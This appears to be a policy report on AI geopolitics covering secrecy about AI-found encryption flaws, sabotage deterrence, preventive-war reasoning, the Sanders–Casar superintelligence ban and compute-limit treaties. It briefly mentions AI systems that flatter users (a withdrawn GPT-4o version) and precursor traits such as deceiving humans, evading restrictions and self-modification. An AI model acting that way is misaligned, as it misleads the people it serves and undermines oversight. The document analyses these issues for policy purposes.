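In 1949 the Soviet Union could not stop the Americans from estimating the date of its first nuclear test. In this case, the companies decided what rivals would learn about when the discoveries were made, and said only that they had come "in recent months". A foreign government could not tell how long Washington had known about flaws in encryption that its own ministries might be using.

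That does not mean the United States was seeking dominance. American authorities urged a faster move to encryption without these flaws, whereas a government that wanted to exploit them for as long as possible would have kept quiet. The companies also had an ordinary reason for secrecy, because publishing the methods would have helped criminals. But a rival would see much the same secrecy whether a company was acting responsibly or hiding a weapon.

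Anthropic had been much more open when less was at stake. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* explained attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither finding affected any system in use. If companies publish harmless discoveries but withhold dangerous ones, outsiders will have less information about the capabilities they fear most.

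The announcements of that week also failed to produce a shared understanding of the danger. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the confusion began with rumours that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a problem with large implications for encryption. On Monday 30 November, Anthropic reported a theoretical attack on some of the newer encryption standards. Independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical, and it was unrelated to the weaknesses announced later. On Wednesday, the National Security Agency urged organisations to upgrade their encryption faster because of what AI companies had told the government in private. The same day, it joined a separate statement that there was no "immediate and widespread threat".

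Even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how serious the problem was, and the price of Bitcoin fell sharply. American companies issued the joint statement on Saturday partly to calm people down. They had the government's support and a mostly friendly audience. A rival's military planners would have had more reason to assume the worst.

### How well the replies hold up

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that AGI would be a useless trigger and call it a "vacuous" threshold. The original paper on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction also described AGI as having no clear finish line, and listed three capabilities to watch instead: highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A red line is a limit that would provoke a response if a rival crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is fully autonomous research that develops the next generation of AI. Hendrycks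 has given the example of thousands of AIs doing this work, which he thought would take months and be visible from outside.

This is a better trigger than AGI because it could directly produce the feared lead. But it would still be hard to observe. A foreign analyst who detected OpenAI's 10,000 agents at work on the Navier–Stokes problem would also have had to find out whether they were proving a theorem or designing OpenAI's next model.

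MIRI also warns that a state could approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. A company could do this unintentionally. If AI gradually took over its researchers' work, no particular week would mark the start of autonomous research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Courts apply words like "reasonable" without defining them precisely. Delaney adds that Russia does not know exactly which aircraft incursion would make a NATO country shoot, and that this uncertainty probably makes it more careful.

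These examples answer the criticism that MAIM lacks an exact threshold, but not the criticism that states cannot see what their rivals are doing. Radar operators can track an aircraft that crosses a border, and everyone knows when a power grid fails. The parties may be unsure where the limit is, but they usually know what happened. Under MAIM they could disagree about both, and talks about the limit would not settle disputes over the facts.

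Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state could use early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that it had crossed a line. That might work with a public cyberattack and a clear explanation. Covert sabotage works less well as a warning, because engineers may not notice it or may blame a damaged training run on a software fault. This weakens their claim that MAIM does not depend on knowing who attacked, because an anonymous attack can delay a project without the victim learning whose limit it crossed or how to avoid the next attack.

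Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they blame AI races in general rather than MAIM. This is partly fair, because governments would be tempted to sabotage a frightening project even if nobody had written about MAIM, and they would have the same poor evidence. However, Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If that happened, a government with weak evidence would face less criticism for acting on it, so MAIM would be responsible for at least some of the added danger.

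The claim that data centres are visible and vulnerable is stronger. The buildings are so large and give off so much heat that states would struggle to hide them underground, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few fragile links. These features help an attacker find targets, but they reveal much less about what the computers inside are doing.

Hendrycks and Khoja's point about lax security may not hold for long. In their December statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had tightened security around their most capable models. According to Mills, Anthropic also delayed early training of a recent model to allow more security work. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival that hardens its project despite demands for openness and milder attacks would confirm its "belligerent intentions". But a company has good reasons to keep thieves away from a model that can find flaws in encryption,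 and it would take many of the same measures if it were helping its government race for dominance.

More openness would help with most of these problems, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to get it. They see sabotage as a temporary form of deterrence that could lead to inspections and more precise limits. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs a credible threat to make its rival accept inspections, but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead threaten something it can already see, such as ordinary data centres or targets unrelated to AI, but then it would be demanding access by blackmail.

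MIRI would set the limit earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power that leading models require. Hendrycks and Khoja also allow for earlier limits if autonomous research turns out to be too close to superintelligence. A rival could check such a limit far more easily than it could judge a model's abilities. But the limit would apply long before anyone had built a dangerous system, and MIRI accepts that it would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

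## Preventive attack when a rival's progress is uncertain

Even without a doctrine like MAIM, a government might attack a rival's AI projects if it feared the rival was about to gain a decisive lead. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Kreps, Brundage and colleagues examined how a race to AGI could lead a government to launch such an attack. RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the essays. The contributors disagree about whether the main danger is uncertainty or speed.

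### A long wait or a fast race

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Governments then know that powerful AI is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what they intend. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's project is defensive tends to assume the worst and expand its own, which alarms the rival in turn, a pattern known as the security dilemma. Striking early can then look safer than facing a stronger enemy later. Kreps concludes that a fast and fairly open move to AGI could be safer than a slow and secret one because it would shorten the period of uncertainty.

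Kreps also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate a crisis, for example to work out how a rival would interpret a blockade, and compatible simulations might stop them from misreading each other. She assumes that the main governments could see benchmark results, the scale of training and similar signs, though nobody would have to publish a model. She acknowledges that a state that became more open while its rival stayed secretive could end up at a disadvantage.

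Her argument depends on the period of uncertainty ending. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of uncertainty carries a 2 per cent risk of war. The total risk is about 33 per cent over twenty years and about 18 per cent over ten, so a race that shortens the period from twenty years to ten looks safer. But if racing raises the yearly risk to 5 per cent, the total over ten years is about 40 per cent. And if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived, the uncertainty may continue after those ten years.

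Kreps attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to deep uncertainty between the superpowers. The Korean War and the Cuban Missile Crisis both came after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, so even a clear threshold event did not remove that uncertainty.

Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because companies and governments skip safety work when being first is an advantage. In 2023 companies sometimes held models back for many months before release, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed the companies to relax safeguards if competitors did. The break-in at Hugging Face the following year fits Brundage's warning, though it does not prove that haste was the cause.

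Brundage expects crises such as a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other faster than people can intervene, much as trading programs did in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Another is an attack to stop a rival's progress. The superpowers had years to work out nuclear deterrence and set up hotlines, but AI could change the strategic position within weeks or months. A government that thought a rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

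Kreps and Brundage both want more openness but disagree about whether a race would produce it, and events since they wrote favour Brundage. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, but AI advanced much faster in 2026 than that timeline implied. Companies published plenty of test scores, yet outsiders still had to guess how good the unreleased models were, partly because of competition, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's study of its research showed.

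### What leaders think they could lose

Karl Mueller, a RAND analyst who co-wrote the institute's early critique of MAIM, points out that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential. He doubts that the US government could do much about this, because companies seeking investment get more attention and have an incentive to oversell it. Foreign military planners, as well as investors, could read Jensen Huang's announcement about AGI.

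In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also raised expectations by recommending a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It described AGI both as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher and is close to superintelligence. A Chinese planner who took the recommendation seriously would have learned that influential Americans wanted to win a race, but not how anyone would know when it was over.

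China might not want to attack even if it expected to lose a race to AGI. Mueller suggests it could let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case spying would be more useful than sabotage. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control AGI built by a private company.

The political scientist James Fearon argues that leaders have less to fear from a rival's AGI than many people assume. A state with nuclear weapons can destroy an invader's cities without first defeating its army, and Fearon does not expect AGI to change this. To avoid retaliation, a state with AGI would have to destroy all of its enemy's weapons in one surprise attack or stop every weapon launched in return. It would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores at the same time, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. The enemy could add decoys,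 disconnect its control systems from outside networks, and choose between plans by tossing a coin in private. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a city.

Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. If he is right, a country that reached AGI first could become far richer and better armed and still be unable to conquer a nuclear power, so its nuclear-armed rivals would gain less by attacking it beforehand.

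States without nuclear weapons can take little reassurance from this argument. Fearon also accepts that AGI could improve a first strike's chances of success enough to start a new arms race and make leaders more nervous in a crisis. Among other defences, he suggests protecting nuclear communications with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make some encryption look less dependable, but properly used random codes on paper do not rely on the same mathematics.

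### When a probable false alarm is enough

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such beliefs could lead to an attack. Suppose an attack costs a government 10 units whether or not it works. If the rival really is close to a decisive lead, the government expects to lose 80 units, and an attack has a 50 per cent chance of preventing that loss. If *p* is the chance that the rival is close, attacking pays when

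*p* × 0.5 × 80 > 10, which means *p* > 25 per cent.

At first the government puts the chance at 10 per cent, so it waits. Then its analysts notice a warning sign, such as a laboratory's best researchers suddenly ceasing to publish. They think this sign appears in 80 per cent of cases where a rival is close and 20 per cent of cases where it is not. The chance that the rival is close rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31 per cent.

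That is above 25 per cent, so the government attacks. In 100 similar situations it would attack 26 times, and 18 of those attacks (about 69 per cent) would follow false warnings about rivals that were not close. Four of the eight attacks on rivals that were close would fail, and the government would miss another two close rivals that showed no sign. By its own accounting it would still gain overall, spending 260 units to avert losses of 320.

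Small changes in belief can reverse the decision. If Fearon persuaded the government that it would lose only 60 units, the cut-off would rise to 33 per cent and the government would not attack. It would also not attack if it feared retaliation enough to expect to lose 15 units by attacking, because the cut-off would then be 37.5 per cent.

Attacks are harder to discourage when the attacker would lose very little by them because, as Mueller notes, a state then has little reason to refrain even when success is unlikely. If the government in this example would lose 1 unit by attacking, the cut-off falls to 2.5 per cent. It would then attack even when its analysts had looked for the warning sign and found nothing, because the chance that the rival was close would still be about 2.7 per cent.

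The 50 per cent chance of success is also uncertain, because an attacker can hit only the sites it knows about. American bombers missed some of Iraq's nuclear sites in 1991 partly for this reason. States have not always waited for proof of a weapons programme. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann studied nuclear programmes that states attacked or seriously planned to attack, and many of them were officially peaceful and under international inspection.

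### Why nobody could measure the error rates

To get the figures of 80 and 20 per cent for how often a sign appears, analysts would have to sort past projects into those that were close and those that were not. Historians can do this fairly well for nuclear programmes because they usually know which states built a bomb and when. For AGI, the sorting would depend on which definition of AGI the analysts used.

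Suppose analysts have complete records of 100 past AI projects, 26 of which showed the warning sign. They could sort the same projects in three ways:

| Definition of AGI | Projects that were close | Close projects with the sign | Sign appears when close | Sign appears when not close | Chance that a project with the sign is close |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 30 | 20 | 67% | 9% | 77% |
| Middling | 10 | 8 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
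| Strict | 2 | 2 | 100% | 24% | 8% |

The warning sign has no error rate until analysts choose a definition. About three warnings in four were genuine under the loose definition, but fewer than one in ten were under the strict one, and an analyst using either would have read the records correctly. With a cut-off of 25 per cent, the government would attack under the loose and middle definitions but not under the strict one.

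A loose definition of AGI should also mean a smaller expected loss, since it includes less dangerous projects. But officials who have only the word "AGI" to work with could easily combine the high probability from a loose definition with the catastrophic loss from a strict one. An attack would then look much more attractive than if they had used either definition consistently.

Fearon describes an extreme case of this problem. If people may assume AGI has any power the laws of physics allow, they can imagine unlimited losses, and the only rational policy would be to destroy all AGI work everywhere. An unlimited loss reduces the cut-off in the calculation above to zero.

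A preventive attack on an AI laboratory would be hard to judge even in hindsight. After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, inspectors searched the country and found no active nuclear weapons programme, which showed that the warnings had been wrong. But the attacker of an AI laboratory could insist that AGI had been months away, and the victim could deny it, even if both agreed on what the laboratory's models could do.

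Governments have not agreed on the warning signs. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a meeting where two members of Congress and a group of security experts discussed what might indicate a move towards more general and autonomous AI. They also looked for "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking whatever the signs meant.

### What models of preventive war add

Political scientists have modelled similar decisions mathematically, mostly for nuclear weapons. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) found that peace prevails when a rival can perfectly observe a state's decision to invest in new military power, because a state that expects to be caught and attacked does not start. If the state might escape detection, it may be tempted to build in secret and reveal the weapon only once it is finished. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence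 of a programme.

The invented numbers above help explain why secrecy leaves both sides uncertain. If the government attacked after every warning, fewer rivals would risk a bid for a decisive lead. If the share making one fell from 10 to 5 per cent, a warning would raise the chance of a bid to only about 17 per cent. The government would then stop attacking, which would encourage more bids. The two pressures balance when about 8 per cent of rivals are making a bid. At that point a warning raises the chance to 25 per cent, and three-quarters of attacks hit rivals that are not making one. A threat that deters bids therefore makes a larger share of the remaining attacks mistaken.

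Leading AI companies advertise that they are trying to build AGI, but rivals cannot see how far the work has got. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a similar situation, in which a nuclear programme advances partly by luck from an early stage to a late one. In each round, a rival state either learns which stage the programme has reached or learns nothing. If the rival would go to war over a late-stage programme, it generally tolerates the programme at first, then attacks when it learns that the late stage has begun or when it has gone too long without news.

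Uncertainty about a rival's progress can lead to a surprise bomb, as with the Soviet test in 1949, or to a crisis that passes when reassuring intelligence arrives. It can also lead to what Bas and Coe call a "mistaken" preventive war, in which a state attacks after a long period without intelligence, although its rival's programme is still at an early stage.

They compared the model with 219 historical cases. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, states attacked in only about 6 per cent of peacetime cases where intelligence estimates suggested success was less than four years away, and in 1.9 per cent where it seemed further off. States were more than 14 times as likely to seriously consider an attack when success seemed near. This supports the idea that estimates of progress matter, but at those rates the data can include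 at most about a dozen attacks.

In Bas and Coe's model, better intelligence does not always prevent proliferation. A government that can see that a rival's programme is still at an early stage may relax, and the programme may then advance quickly before the government looks again. A government with worse intelligence might have attacked by then, perhaps by mistake.

Bas and Coe's proofs assume that if a state succeeds in getting nuclear weapons, this immediately becomes common knowledge. A state watching its rival can therefore take some reassurance from the absence of news, because it means that the rival has not finished. It could not take the same reassurance with AGI, because no agreed moment marks AGI's arrival.

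The table below shows the difference for a rival that has a 30 per cent chance of completing the early stage in each round and a 50 per cent chance of completing the late stage once it gets there, possibly in the same round. These chances are invented. The figures for visible success use Bas and Coe's formula, and the others drop their assumption that everyone would know if the rival succeeded.

| Rounds without news | Late stage, if success would be visible | Late stage, if success would be hidden | Already finished, if success would be hidden |
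|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 18% | 33% |
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 73% |
| 10 | 42% | 2% | 95% |

When a rival's success would be visible, the watcher's suspicion that the rival has reached the late stage levels off at about 43 per cent, because a rival that had reached it long ago would probably have finished by now and everyone would know. If the late stage were much harder, with a 10 per cent chance of success per round, this suspicion would reach 94 per cent after ten rounds. When success would be hidden, the watcher becomes almost certain that the rival has already finished, even though nothing visible has happened.

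A government that foresaw this might attack at the outset, while it was still confident that its rival did not yet have AGI. Or it might wait, decide after a few rounds that it was probably too late, and hold back to avoid provoking a rival that might already have AGI. The formula gives the probabilities but cannot predict which option a government would choose.

### Why uncertainty might hold an attacker back

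The same figures offer some support for a more hopeful view, because when success is hidden, the chance that the rival is in the late stage never rises above 18 per cent, and so no round looks like the last good opportunity to stop it. A visible milestone can create such an opportunity. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, both before they started operating.

Without a deadline, a government also has good reason to wait for more evidence. In the earlier calculation, it gains about 2.3 units on average by attacking after one warning. If it instead waits for a second, independent sign with the same error rates, and attacks only if that sign appears, its average gain rises to about 6 units because it avoids most false alarms. Waiting is better unless the delay cuts the attack's chance of success from 50 per cent to below about 31 per cent.

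Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time. Any lead would be short, and nobody would be sure how large it was or how long it would last, so they see less reason for dramatic action. Mueller adds that leaders tend to avoid war when they know the risk is large. Doubts about how a rival would fight back, or which countries would help it, also encourage caution. Defenders of MAIM argue that vague threats can make the leading country more careful too.

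This restraint depends on leaders believing that they can safely wait. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation. Leaders who share Brundage's expectation of decisive changes within weeks may not wait for a second warning, and they could come to expect such changes without any visible milestone.

The risks of an attack probably matter more than uncertainty about a rival's progress. A missile strike on a nuclear power's data centres could start a catastrophic war, so a government would want strong evidence before ordering one, and it is unlikely to get it. Hacking or covert sabotage is far less risky, and a state that expects to remain anonymous has little fear of retaliation. Uncertainty is therefore much more likely to prevent open attacks than covert ones. But covert attacks can still lead to war if the victim discovers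 them, and Mueller urges governments not to try them against a serious adversary unless they are prepared for exposure and escalation.

Because governments may never get a reliable warning, Frelinger and Mueller recommend measures that would be useful however AI develops and would keep the United States' long-term options open.

A deal could remove the reason for an attack. In another study of nuclear programmes, Bas and Coe found that a deal is possible only if damaging conflict would occur without one. Deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and least likely in between. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and carry on with its programme. Negotiators of an AGI deal would first have to agree on what counted as early and late.

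## Bans and treaties that must define what they forbid

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which could send people to prison for building superintelligence. A criminal law has to describe what it forbids, so the bill needed a definition that a court could apply. A treaty between rivals would also need a definition, and each side would have to check whether the other was complying.

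### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The sponsors raised the bill's capability threshold before they introduced it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early summary by Sanders and Casar, covered any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. A system that only matches people is AGI, so this version would have banned AGI as well. The bill itself applies to a system that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It also applies to any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

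The bill also bans systems that fall short of superintelligence but have a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the definition as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, including the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displayed even one of these traits, and use inside a company would count as deployment.

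A new Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of scientific and technical advisers, would write the rules. Developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get the department's approval before a public release. But in a prosecution, a court would have to decide whether the system had a listed trait. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports penalties of up to 20 years in prison in some cases. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a court could convict a developer who ignored an obvious risk that a model had such a trait.

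### Whether the bill covers existing AI

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already have. It cites the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". People could argue about whether the doubling that METR found at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill also covers a system that can automate research.

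It is unclear how much automation would be enough to trigger a ban. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were completing 26 per cent of its AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier. Lawyers could use that figure to argue either that the company had crossed the threshold or that it had not. Deceiving humans is an even broader trait, because almost any chatbot can produce a false statement that somebody believes.

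Casar answered that the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, since the pause applies only to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. But the ban on precursor traits, as Reason describes it, applies to any system that displays such a trait. The sponsors seem to want the ban to cover the leading models, since they announced the bill by listing what those models could already do. The objection is more serious for the many ordinary products, such as a programming assistant that makes AI researchers somewhat faster.

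In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once, without defining it, so the narrower bill would need its own definition. If it borrowed Anthropic's threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress, a prosecutor would have to prove the doubling beyond reasonable doubt, and METR's estimate for Anthropic was far too uncertain for that.

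Gary Marcus also opposed the bill. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he supported a new AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but thought a permanent ban by one country went too far. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. Cappelletti gave it little chance of passing in the Congress of 2026, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if it has not passed when that Congress ends in January.

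### Forbidding an outcome or an earlier step

Some campaigners want a ban to define AGI as any AI that could lead to human extinction. The lawyer Katalina Hernandez argues against this in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*. If a law depends on the outcome, nobody can prove a breach until the damage is done, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce the law.

That is too strong if the definition concerns what a system could do, as the second half of the Sanders–Casar definition does. Courts often judge a danger before anyone is hurt, as they do with unsafe buildings. But a prosecutor would still need a system to examine, and if that system could disempower humanity, a conviction after its developers had built it might come too late.

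Hernandez would therefore forbid earlier steps. Her illustrative examples are AI that can copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. She would also impose strict liability, which holds a company liable even if it took every possible care. The precursor list in the Sanders–Casar bill takes a similar approach, but many of the traits it lists are as hard to measure as superintelligence.

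In *what could a policy banning agi look like*, the LessWrong writer TsviBT asked whether a vague definition of AGI is much of an obstacle, since the law uses vague definitions all the time. Hernandez replies that society can survive a court that confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive the equivalent mistake about AGI. She also expects companies to go as close to the legal limit as their lawyers allow, as multinationals do with tax. The European Union's AI Act already bans some systems, such as those that score people on their social behaviour. But companies may still build them internally, and the usual penalty for selling or using them is a fine, which a rich company can treat as a cost of doing business.

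The Sanders–Casar bill avoids both of those weaknesses by covering development and making violations punishable by prison. The criminal penalty makes the bill's vagueness more of a problem, because American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The US assault weapons ban of 1994 shows how specific such laws usually are. It covered newly made magazines that held more than 10 rounds or that someone could readily convert to hold more. A court can count rounds, and a gunsmith can testify about how hard a conversion is. Experts would have more trouble testifying about what an AI model could do after modification. A new harness alone can greatly change a model's results, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

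### What the weapons treaties forbid

Hernandez's model is nuclear arms control, which she says bans specific, measurable things. She cites a ban on tests of any yield, the quantities of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a limit on missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These figures are real, but most are not treaty limits.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one or mention a yield. The United States and others interpret the ban as a "zero yield" standard, and the United States has accused Russia of breaking that standard with small tests. The treaty has never come into force, because several of the states that must ratify it have not done so.

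The International Atomic Energy Agency calls the 8 and 25 kilograms "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which a state might be able to make a bomb. Inspectors use them to decide how closely to watch a site. A state that accepts inspection can lawfully own far more, as Japan does with over 40 tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement among exporting countries to restrict what they sell. It does not stop anyone from owning such missiles.

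These examples support Hernandez's view that inspectors need something to measure. But they also show that a number can be useful without setting the limit of a ban, because inspectors can use it to decide when to look more closely.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, combines a broad ban with specific lists. It treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The lists name the most worrying chemicals and state how much of each a country may make or must declare. In 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on the lists. The broad ban still covered it, and in 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichoks to the strictest list.

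An AI treaty could copy this combination, which gives some support to TsviBT's side of the argument. A general ban on superintelligence would cover methods that nobody had foreseen, and inspectors could use a list of measurable activities to decide where to look. The comparison with chemical weapons is weakest when it comes to judging purpose, because a tonne of nerve agent has no plausible civilian use, while a company could want AI that automates research for ordinary commercial reasons.

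### A limit on training compute

The most common measurable substitute for AGI is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers must plan it in advance because it determines how many chips they need and for how long. A regulator can therefore apply a limit before the system exists, which addresses Hernandez's complaint about timing. Hernandez expected policymakers to choose such limits but disliked them, because companies can plan around a number.

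Laws and proposals have set very different figures:

| Law or proposal | Training operations | What happens above that figure |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²² | Declaration and monitoring |
| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ | Prohibition |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Duties to notify, test, report and secure |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 10²⁵ | Pause, then a federal charter |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Duties to publish and report |
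| Aguirre's proposal | 10²⁷ | Prohibition |

The two laws already in force impose duties at these levels but no bans. Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can change the threshold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish information about new models and report dangerous incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

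MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations until developers could build superintelligence safely. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, proposed a ban on runs above 10²⁷ operations in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. MIRI's limit would therefore prevent anyone from training GPT-4 again with the original methods, while Aguirre's would allow a run 50 times as large.

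Negotiators could agree to count operations and still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how many to allow. To choose a limit, they have to guess how much computation a dangerous system needs, and that guess depends partly on what they consider dangerous.

A fixed figure also becomes more permissive over time, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Suppose methods become three times as efficient each year. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations after two years would be as good as one that would have needed

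10²⁵ × 3 × 3 = 9 × 10²⁵

operations when the limit was set. The treaty's number would not have changed, but it would allow nine times the effective compute. To keep the real limit where it was, the parties would have to cut the figure to about 1.1 × 10²⁴. At the same rate, it would take a little over six years for a limit of 10²⁴ to allow what 10²⁷ allows now, so MIRI's limit would by then be as loose as Aguirre's is today.

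Tripling is a reasonable assumption for the years before AI contributed much to research. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold improvement a year. If AI doubled the pace of that research, efficiency would rise ninefold each year, and a fixed compute limit would allow 81 times the effective compute after two years.

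A treaty could lower the limit automatically or let a technical body lower it. An automatic schedule might move too fast or too slowly, while any state about to exceed the limit could block a body that needed every party's consent. MIRI's draft would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, including work on more efficient methods. That would address the cause of the problem, but someone would again have to define which research counts. A few people with modest equipment can also test an idea that later saves a large run a thousand times the computation used in the test.

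Even a precise limit can lead to disputes over measurement. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the United States said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded this limit, but seismologists disagreed, partly because the rock under the Soviet test site carried shock waves differently from the rock in Nevada. The two countries measured explosions together at each other's sites in 1988, and the treaty came into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better checks.

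### Computation after the main training run

Developers can also improve a system after its main training run, for instance by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. The EU AI Act and SB 53 count the computation used for this toward the total. MIRI's draft sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations for it. Otherwise, a state could keep improving a large existing model without starting a new run.

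Running a finished model uses computation too. Extra computing power raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1 without further training, and OpenAI's proof on fluid motion relied on thousands of agents working in parallel. A treaty that limited only training would not limit how many copies of a model a state ran, or for how long.

Aguirre would therefore also limit how fast a system runs, to 10²⁰ operations a second. This would stop a state from making up for a weaker model with unlimited computing power, but the limit depends on what counts as one system. An inspector might count 10,000 agents that share their results across five data centres as a single system, while their owner might count them as 10,000 small ones.

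Limits on one kind of weapon have pushed competition into others before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the size and number of battleships, but for cruisers it capped only size, at 10,000 tons. The major navies then built a generation of cruisers at that limit. Limits on training would probably push companies to compete through the computation they use after training. The treaty still stopped a race in battleships, and a training limit could also be worth having if it slowed the most dangerous work by several years.

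### Inspecting chips and data centres

To check whether a compute limit is being followed, inspectors would first need to find the chips. Large data centres are hard to hide from satellites, and electricity records can also reveal them. Because only a few companies make the most advanced chips, inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to its owner. Smuggled chips and those sold before the treaty would be harder to trace.

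The lower the limit, the smaller the data centre that inspectors must be able to find. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, 1,000 of them could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month, and they would fit in an ordinary commercial building. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s would need about five years for the same run, so anyone cheating below the monitoring threshold would make slow progress. Better chips would shorten these times, as would training methods that reduced the number of operations a dangerous system needs.

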